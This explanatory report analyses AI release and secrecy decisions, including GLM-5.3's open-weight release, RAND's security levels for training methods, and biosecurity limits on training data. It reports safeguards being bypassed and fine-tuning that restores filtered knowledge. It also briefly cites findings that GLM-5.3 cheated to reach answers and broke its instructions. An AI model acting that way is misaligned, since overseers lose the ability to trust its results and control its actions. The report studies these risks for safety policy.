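| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed within the six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

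GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of the closed models at finding flaws, but well behind them at building exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). The last row calls for some caution because, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, Z.AI adjusted the time limit for each model's speed and did not run the closed models itself.

The reassuring result for gpt-oss may not hold for other models. OpenAI found that further training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, whereas Z.AI more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores for building exploits without changing the base model. Z.AI had the resources of a full developer, and gpt-oss may have had less room to improve. But the weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another group with similar resources could in principle have used them to reach a similar level. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 should therefore have included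 an attempt to find out how far such training could improve the model.

Z.AI published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline. The licence allows almost any use, with one added condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.AI if it sells others access to the model, has real control over what goes into it, and belongs to a group whose revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into a specific feature of a product or only pass requests on to another host.

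This licence can influence how a few very large companies host the model, which might protect many of their customers, but it cannot stop a criminal who has downloaded a copy. *Beyond the Binary* mentions an allegation that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions often disappear when people upload altered versions. Z.AI also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence without review. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the larger model 94,403 times.

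Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, but they do not assign it a zone. Z.AI helped write the framework after deciding how to release the model. It treated the model as yellow for eleven days, giving access to vetted partners, and then published the weights, which is the treatment for green.

A green rating requires the risk to be broadly acceptable even after someone has altered the model maliciously. The model did not become less capable in those eleven days, and publication widened the deployment environment and the range of possible attackers. With 753 billion parameters, the full model needs expensive hardware, but by 2 September other people had published compressed versions, and one set had 74,544 downloads. Only a large improvement in resilience, or evidence that the risk had been low from the start, could have justified moving the model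 from yellow to green.

Anthropic's tests make it hard to believe that the starting risk is low. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits on its own. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but they failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but that defenders could benefit too.

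Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but other testers support the part about capability. CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, according to the security company Irregular, the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks and broke its instructions in separate tests.

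The comparison of safeguards is less informative than it looks, because a skilled developer could have trained away GLM-5.3's refusals even if it had refused every request. Weak refusals matter mainly because they let ordinary users get dangerous help without waiting for someone more skilled to alter the model. The 50 exploits matter more for judging the risk from well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic had faced a similar decision with Mythos Preview in April and kept much tighter control. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could find complex flaws, turn them into building blocks and combine these into a complete attack. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

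Both companies gave defenders a head start, but Anthropic kept the weights private, so it could extend the restriction, add users one by one or withdraw access if something went wrong. Z.AI promised from the beginning to publish within about two weeks, so its partners had only that long to prepare, whatever they found, unless Z.AI broke its promise. Z.AI also said that a "trusted access" programme would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. It can enforce that limit on its own service, but can do little to enforce it once anyone can run the full model elsewhere.

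Anthropic's approach also has drawbacks, because the company chose which defenders to trust and everyone else had to wait. A hospital security team outside the programme would find GLM-5.3 more useful than Anthropic's model, which it was not allowed to use.

### Did the delay reduce the risk?

On the favourable reading, the delay let the people best placed to repair software use the model before attackers could, and gave everyone else notice that a capable hacking model was about to become public. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports 2,436 vulnerabilities logged across 269 open-source projects, though not necessarily repaired. The delay may also have set a useful precedent, because a developer that has once held back weights for safety will find it harder to defend publishing a more dangerous model the day it is announced.

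On the unfavourable reading, the delay did little more than postpone the release. The model was as capable on 25 August as it had been on 14 August. Z.AI had said it would use the time to strengthen the safeguards, yet Anthropic later got past them easily. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells closed models, publicly warned about open-weight models of this kind on 17 August. It also describes Z.AI's restrictions as temporary and those of OpenAI and Anthropic as permanent.

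A short delay is worth having mainly if defenders use it to repair flaws, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier invented example, attackers made 20 attempts a year and their chance of success rose from 1% to 3%, which meant 0.4 extra successful attacks a year. Postponing that rise by eleven days would prevent only about 0.012 attacks (0.4 × 11/365). If partners also used the time to repair enough flaws to lower the chance of success from 3% to 2.9%, the repairs would prevent 0.02 attacks every year, and after about seven months they would have prevented more attacks than the delay itself.

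By 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw this as weakening the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the weights had been public for only six weeks. Attackers rarely announce which model they used, and Z.AI cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. The lack of known attacks also does not show that delaying the release helped, since there might have been none without the delay.

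The favourable reading is plausible for the flaws that partners found and repaired in time. The unfavourable reading seems more accurate for the model's overall danger, because eleven days is very short compared with the years people will have to use the weights. Defenders probably gained more from the four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, when they had a model of similar ability and the public did not. Z.AI could make its delay easier to judge by publishing how many flaws its partners had repaired by 25 August, and how often the safeguards failed before and after it tried to strengthen them.

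## Should training methods, code and research papers be kept secret?

Z.AI more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores for building exploits by training it further. Anyone can download the improved model, but another developer would need Z.AI's methods, not just the weights, to learn exactly how to get the same improvement in a different model.

Methods are harder to keep secret than weights. A developer can lock a weight file on a guarded server, but its methods are spread across code, slides, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described what protecting these methods would require.

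### Three kinds of algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights by the stage at which a developer uses them. Training insights, such as the transformer and scaling laws, change what the developer trains or how they train it. Scaling laws predict how much a model will improve with more data, computing power or parameters, so a developer can plan an expensive training run.

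Post-training insights help developers improve a base model after the most expensive stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer.

Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the text and a large one checks it, which is faster than having the large one write everything. Some insights fit in one sentence, such as the discovery that models often solve problems better when a user asks them to reason step by step.

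Training insights mostly benefit organisations that can afford to train a model. Post-training and inference insights cost little to apply, so a small team or even one person could use them to get better performance from a model that is already public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that these insights may deserve particular attention for that reason.

### What is a stolen method worth?

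A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, whereas a stolen weight file gives them the use of only one. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An adversary that stole this method before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but could have made each of its later language models much more useful.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power to keep up. If it stole the newer methods, it could close the gap without buying more chips.

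Developers of frontier models have also increased the computing power they use about fivefold a year. Together, the two trends have had roughly the same effect as increasing computing power fifteenfold a year without changing methods.

The eight-month figure is an average over many improvements of different sizes, so it doesn't show how much any one of them contributed. It also covers only the period up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Amodei's later estimate, that costs fall fourfold a year, implies somewhat faster progress but is in the same range.

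A method is of little use to someone who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although they could sell it to someone who has them. DeepSeek, often cited as proof that clever methods can replace money, relied on both. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give its methods part of the credit. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, so few thieves could have done much with its methods.

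### Why some methods are hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six characteristics of an insight. The first four in the table affect how easily it leaks, and the last two affect how much an adversary would want it.

| Characteristic | Easier to keep, or less worth stealing | Harder to keep, or more worth stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code | A tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain |
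| Access | A small research team knows it | Engineers across the company need it for their work |
| Medium and location | It is in one secured set of files | It is in code, slides, messages and people's heads |
| Observability | Nothing in the model's behaviour gives it away | Users can see it, as when a model reasons before it answers |
| Transferability | It suits one type of model | It works on many models and kinds of hardware |
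| Shelf life | Rivals will find or surpass it within weeks | It may stay uniquely useful for years |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how complicated it is. Complicated insights are harder to steal, so a developer can't count on its most valuable ones being the hardest to steal. The central idea of the transformer, for example, is short enough that someone could have given it away in a phone call or at a party.

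A developer also gains less by withholding a paper if customers can work out its main idea by using the product, since the paper would add only the details. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct facts about a model too. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its yearly review of AI, reports that frontier laboratories have stopped disclosing their models' parameter counts, but that others can still estimate how much computing power went into training.

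The twenty security and AI specialists who advised the RAND team worried most about people. An employee may unintentionally reveal a method in a casual conversation or a conference talk. The specialists judged that even amateurs could exploit several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. If a company stops publishing papers but neglects these risks, it probably does more to keep its methods from honest researchers than from thieves.

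### Five levels of protection

RAND's framework matches five levels of security to five kinds of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
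| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments with codenames; monitoring of staff for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A state-backed group of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet; two people to open the most sensitive material; limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Separate shielded buildings; security-cleared staff; no remote work; possibly living quarters on site |

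RAND expects each of the first four security levels to stop most attacks of the kind it is designed for. It says only that one could plausibly claim the same of the fifth.

The first two levels are ordinary good practice and add little burden. At level 3, staff begin to notice the restrictions, and the top two levels change how a laboratory works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a researcher on a data team who wants to know how a secret training recipe responds to different mixes of data. At level 1, she can open the recipe's files. At level 3, a colleague with access writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. At level 4, two people have to approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the summary leaked.

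At level 5 she doesn't even know who works on the recipe, so she sends her question through an administrator. Two researchers prepare the answer, a security officer checks it, and someone carries it to her building on a storage device. Without these rules, she might have got the answer by talking to a colleague over lunch.

In return, an attacker who takes over her account learns almost nothing about the recipe. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, and level 5 forbids anyone from belonging to two of the top compartments. The specialists largely agreed that strong protection was necessary against states and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost. Those from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of measures such as soundproof rooms, which most from intelligence work considered essential.

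Slower research also shrinks the lead that secrecy is meant to protect. If the restrictions slow a developer's research by a quarter, it makes nine months of progress in a year, so secrecy helps it commercially only if rivals are set back by more than three months. A government worried about a hostile state might accept the restrictions even if they set that state back by less.

RAND declines to say which insights a developer should keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question of whether to spread general improvements in AI "highly contested" and think the answer may change as new capabilities appear. Once a developer has decided that a method needs protecting, it can use their levels to work out what that protection would require.

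### When does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing research can help some people misuse a technology and help others prevent that misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that decide which effect is larger.

Publishing research helps attackers less if they would have gained the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves, hearing it from one another or reading someone else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the last possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Estimates of marginal risk, by contrast, usually exclude any harm that a rival's paper would have caused anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule keeps developers from all publishing because each expects the others to. But it can also lead a researcher to withhold something that becomes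 public a month later regardless.

The risk also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. Some papers contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useless to an attacker without a large investment. Defensive research can also help attackers, since the design of a detector may show them how to avoid it.

Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a release. A strong scientific idea matters most to very capable groups that had come close to discovering it. Code matters most to less capable groups, because experts could write their own from the paper. Weights matter most to people who can't pay for training. AI tools that write code have probably widened the zone since 2020 by letting less skilled people put a paper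 into practice.

For defenders, too, it matters whether they already had the knowledge and whether they can use it. A warning is worth little if the danger was obvious. The benefit also depends on how many people will start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread. A company can fix its own website in one step, but replacing every lock in a city takes the cooperation of thousands of owners. All of these factors matter more when the possible harm is greater, whether publication favours attackers or defenders.

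### A software flaw and a cloned voice

Publishing a flaw in a program usually helps defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers may well have found the flaw on their own, since finding a flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

An invented example shows how much the patch matters. A few criminals know of a software flaw and use it successfully twice a week. After a researcher publishes the flaw, others start using it too, and there are 12 successful attacks a week until a patch stops them three weeks later, for a total of 36. If the researcher had kept quiet, the original criminals would have reached 36 attacks after 18 weeks and continued. If the researcher had told the software's maker first and published once the patch was ready, most of the 36 attacks would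 not have happened.

Now suppose the researcher publishes a method for imitating a person's voice, and successful frauds again rise from two a week to 12. In a real case that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, criminals telephoned a company using a fake version of its chief executive's voice. They exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which is useful and cannot be patched. Software might detect fake voices, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls, and it would mistake some real voices for fakes. The 12 frauds a week continue until people change how they check who is calling. Publishing the method alerts people to the need for this change, but that helps only the few who would not otherwise have heard about the danger.

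Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles voice cloning, in that AI stands in for a person on the telephone, in emails or on social media. Such misuse often exploits ordinary parts of social life, which are slow and expensive to change.

AI researchers borrowed much of their thinking about publication from computer security. OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of the Brown University students who built their own version of GPT-2 objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, when delays for software flaws often last about one month. The comparison with software flaws makes sense only if something like a patch is coming.

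Researchers published the code for Grover, a model designed to write fake news, partly to help others build defences. Grover could also detect machine-written articles, but when the researchers used the detector to discard those it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector first trained on many of them. A propagandist with a free copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

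Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They wrote this before AI models became good at hacking, which weakens the contrast. If a new training method makes models better at finding software flaws, developers can patch each flaw, but attackers can keep using the method to find more. Defenders gain an advantage only if they use the method first and quickly fix the flaws they find.

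Shevlane and Dafoe's theory applies less well to methods that simply make training cheaper. Such methods are not specifically useful for attack or defence, and the main worry is that they speed up a race between companies or states. The theory leaves out structural dangers of this kind, as well as the benefits of publication for science and the economy.

The case for secrecy is strongest for a cheap method that gives public models a dangerous ability with no good defence against it, such as a recipe for training a model to help make a virus. Secrecy is hard to justify for a method that users can infer from the product, or one that mostly helps people repair things. For a general efficiency improvement, the decision depends on whether one thinks it is good for more developers to progress faster, and neither RAND nor Shevlane and Dafoe claim to settle that.

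A developer can also publish only part of what it knows. It might describe a result without releasing the code, release a defensive tool while keeping the attack private, or share the details only with trusted scientists. A paper without code is harder for unskilled attackers to use, though Shevlane and Dafoe warn that it often prompts others to write the code and publish it.

### What laboratories do

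Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built products on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", according to an excerpt of the report in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The laboratory blocked some papers altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

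DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, still refers to the 2025 rules and mentions no later ones.

A six-month embargo is a modest delay when the concern is misuse. If a method helps attackers and nobody can defend against it, an embargo only postpones the harm unless someone uses the time to prepare. The embargo makes more sense commercially. At the historical rate of progress, methods that are six months newer need about 40% less computing power, a real advantage over competitors in a market where models are replaced every few months. The Financial Times also described the policy's purpose as preventing competitors from benefiting.

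DeepMind may have lost some of its researchers because of secrecy. Nolan reports figures from the firm Zeki Data showing that DeepMind made 49% of the hires for research and advanced engineering in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. The rules can't have been the only cause, and may not have been the main one, because rivals were also offering very high salaries and DeepMind was moving from open-ended research to products.

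If strict rules do drive researchers away, the rules partly defeat their purpose. Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, taking their knowledge of DeepMind's methods with them. Confidentiality agreements may stop former employees from handing over documents, but can't make them forget which experiments failed.

Most AI start-ups publish little in scientific journals. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports that John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues examined all 317 private AI companies that reached a value of over $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. OpenAI alone received nearly 40% of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers.

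These figures overstate the secrecy, because the study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their results. It also measured only private start-ups, which excluded DeepMind. But companies do have a financial incentive to keep AI research secret. A drug company can publish a discovery and still earn money from it through patents, whereas Google patented parts of the transformer and nobody paid Google for it, according to a researcher quoted by 许.

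Some restrictions go beyond protecting methods. DeepMind staff in London objected in November 2026 to a clause that forbids them to disparage the company (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). A month earlier, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, citing trade secrets, sought control over what outside evaluators publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Neither restriction is necessary to protect a training method. An employee can warn the public about a danger without explaining how the model works, and RAND includes protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards.

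### Is safety research different?

Safety research is meant to make models behave as intended or to show where they don't. Withholding it, unlike withholding other methods, leads other developers to release models that are less safe than they could be.

In another invented example, five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, so the expected number of accidents is 0.10. One of them finds a technique that halves the chance. If it keeps the technique secret, the expected number falls only to 0.09, since the other four are no safer. If it publishes the technique and all five adopt it, the expected number falls to 0.05.

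However, the same technique may also make models more capable. RLHF came out of work on getting AI systems to do what people want, but it also made language models far more useful, which helped turn them into popular products. If publishing the technique in the example sped up all five developers and made their models more dangerous, publication would still be better than secrecy as long as each developer's chance of an accident stayed below 1.8%, because five times 1.8% is 0.09, the same as under secrecy. The technique could therefore lose most of its benefit and still be worth publishing. This no longer holds if the other developers ignore the technique or use it only to build stronger models.

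Companies may also withhold safety research for worse reasons. A developer might want to advertise its model as safer than others, or fear bad press from reporting its own model's misbehavior. According to former DeepMind researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the laboratory held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Customers and rival developers could have used both. Research may also go unpublished without any intent to conceal it, because writing a paper takes weeks and many internal results are too small or uncertain to be worth the effort.

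A finding about how a model fails can usually be public even if the experiment was dangerous. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published the results of its worst-case tests but only an outline of the training behind them. Publishing a new way to break a model's safeguards requires more care. If the model is hosted, the researcher can tell the developer first and publish after a repair, as with a software flaw, because the developer can fix the model for everyone. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot repair the copies people already have, so a private warning mainly helps the developer with its next model.

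Developers could share sensitive safety techniques with one another without making them public. This would avoid duplicated work and, compared with publication, give less help to outsiders who want to build stronger models. But it would exclude university researchers, who could have checked the techniques, and any developer the group did not trust, including some whose models most need improving.

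Tighter security could slow safety papers even when a company wants to publish them. RAND's security level 4 includes a review of everything staff publish, and safety researchers often work with the same models and code as the people who develop secret training methods. A company that adopts such a review could give safety papers their own reviewers and a deadline, so they don't wait behind papers that would mostly help competitors.

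## Which training data should be restricted?

A secret training method is of little use without data. Developers have long withheld data because it was private, copyrighted or valuable to competitors. A newer reason is that some data could teach a model to do something dangerous. Biology has the most developed ranking of data by this risk.

Many AI models for biology learn from sequences, such as DNA for genome models and the chains of amino acids that make up proteins for protein models. These models can predict what a mutation will do or propose a new sequence. Their training data is dual-use, because a vaccine designer and someone trying to make a virus more harmful may both want to know which mutations help the virus escape the immune system.

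### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much each type could contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on it. Each level adds technical controls to those of the level below.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main controls added |
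|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most of biology | Anyone | None, though the provider may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users who go through managed access | Access logs, download limits, a stated purpose, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
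| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more contagious, more severe or harder to treat | Users with approval for a particular use | A secure research environment, decoy data, real-time risk checks |
| BDL-4 | How altered viruses with pandemic potential become worse than the natural ones | Users who pass screening beforehand | Facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from, monitoring shared between institutions |

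The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers do not correspond, so an experiment in a biosafety level 3 laboratory does not necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

The largest practical change comes at BDL-3, where researchers stop receiving copies of the data. They work instead in a trusted research environment, a form of structured access in which they run their code where the data is held and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers already work this way. The US programme All of Us has enrolled over 750,000 people, and researchers who want individual records must prove their affiliation, take ethics training and sign an agreement, as Judd (2026) explains in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*. They analyse the records on the programme's system and cannot download them.

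Training a large AI model in such an environment is harder than running statistics in one, because it takes far more computing power. Exporting the trained model could also release the dangerous information. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid researchers to export the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard data, which means a developer that uses such data could not publish the weights.

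Some of the proposed controls don't work well yet. Editing a dataset can remove its hidden marks, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to keep sensitive data masked while researchers use it.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not remove the many viral genomes already public. US law controls who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, but not who may read their genetic sequences, and Judd notes that many of these sequences are in GenBank, a public database. The rules would therefore have the most effect at the upper levels, where data links a virus's genes to its effects. This functional data comes from laboratory experiments, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes its shortage as a current barrier to more capable models. The barrier may weaken as automated laboratories make experiments easier.

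Restricting the upper levels would affect little biological data. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed proposal co-author Jassi Pannu for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, said about 1% of data would face additional restrictions. Pannu mainly objects to anonymous downloads. She told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it".

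### Does leaving data out make a model less capable?

The ranking assumes that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data. Most of the evidence for this comes from two models whose developers deliberately excluded data on viruses.

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. The largest has 98 billion parameters, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), and the company published the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter version. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* explains that the company first removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents from that version's training set. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the removal noticeably reduced the model's performance on virus-related tests.

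*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a genome model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers published the weights, code and dataset, but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As a result, Evo 2's scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses showed no correlation with laboratory measurements. When the developers gave it part of a viral protein to complete, it did about as well as chance, although it could complete genes from many other organisms.

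Because the weights are public, anyone can try to restore the missing knowledge. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that harm people. They measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of options left when it predicts the next letter. DNA has four letters, so a perplexity of 4 is about as bad as guessing.

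Fine-tuning lowered the model's median perplexity from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 harmful viruses absent from its training data. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect only bacteria, reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant. On the viruses used for fine-tuning, perplexity fell much further, to 2.16, so most of the improvement did not carry over to new viruses.

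Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell which mutations help SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, escape immunity. None of the versions had been trained on that virus. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the original model and the control did no better than guessing, while the version fine-tuned on harmful viruses scored 0.59. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8.

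The experiment showed that fine-tuning can restore some ability, but not much. On this task, the altered model was less useful than a specialist tool that people could already get, so its marginal risk was small. But Black and colleagues did not test whether the model could generate viral sequences, which may matter more. They also had to cut the length of DNA it could read at once from a million letters to about 4,000. This may have limited its performance, so a group with more computing power might do better.

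### Could a model work out what it was not shown?

Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data is especially important for dangerous abilities, because it is hard to tell from genes alone how a virus will behave in a living body. They acknowledge that they may be wrong. Several existing models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If large models can generalise well enough from sequences, restricting functional data would achieve much less, and Bloomfield and colleagues say the levels would need revision.

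Some evidence already supports this worry. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* describes a way of combining what several protein models have learned, using only human proteins. The resulting models improved more on viral proteins than on other nonhuman ones. The improvement also appeared in a version of ESM3 whose developers had removed viral sequences from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that Evo 2's internal calculations still contain information relevant to viruses, and that predictions based on them can be about as good as those from an unfiltered model.

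This makes the poor results from Evo 2 less reassuring, because they show only what the model does in ordinary use. A developer that filters its data should also run worst-case tests before treating the filter as a safeguard.

These findings weaken the case for relying on data controls alone, but they concern predictions about proteins and mutations, and designing a dangerous virus would take more than that. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses and want researchers to test them by adding or removing datasets and measuring the effect. Until someone does this systematically, the order of the levels rests largely on expert judgement.

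### Filtering the text that language models learn from

Language models learn about biology from the papers, textbooks and websites in their training data. A developer can filter out the most dangerous text before training. This is especially useful for open-weight models, whose trained refusals are easy to remove. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and train the model on it.

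O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens, using the full text for some models and filtered text for others. The filter first used a list of keywords to flag documents that might help someone create a biological threat. A small AI model then checked the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

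Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted these attacks, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

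The result is encouraging, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and a well-resourced attacker could use more if they could find it. Restricting new data could therefore make filtering more effective. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly suggest that developers of biological models could publish weights with less worry if attackers could not get the data needed for fine-tuning.

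Filtering does not help much if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material given to them in context, for example by a search tool. This is a serious limit now that many models work as agents with access to the internet. The models they tested were small by current standards, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats rather than success in a laboratory.

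Later work suggests that filtering can become more precise and may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Filtering was also more effective in larger models. Their largest models learned about as much medicine from the filtered text as they would have from unfiltered text with about 7,000 times less computing power. Rathi and Radford did not show that the same would hold for a frontier model and a real threat.

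Filtering is also likely to work better against some dangers than others. Instructions for a particular weapon may appear in only a few documents, which a developer can remove without losing much. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which most customers want, so a filter broad enough to prevent it would ruin the model for ordinary work. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 also gained much of its hacking ability through practice after its initial training, and filtering the original text would not have prevented that.

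A developer that filters dangerous documents out of its training data ends up with a cleaned dataset and a set of rejected documents. The cleaned dataset is safer to publish than the original, but the rejected set could be riskier, even if every document in it is already on the internet, because the developer has already done the work of finding the dangerous ones.

### Would data controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

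Scientists need to share data quickly when a new disease appears. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by an academic at the University of Virginia, applies the proposed levels to early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of SARS-CoV-2 openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and vaccine makers were choosing their designs. The post suggests that much of this functional research would have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

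Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen "causing a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". A later version of the proposal, published in *Science*, would let panels of experts make such exceptions.

An exemption might come too late. In early January nobody knew that the virus would cause a pandemic, and a panel might not have met yet. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. An exemption tied to the first declaration would have come 20 days after the genome was published, and one tied to the second, two months after.

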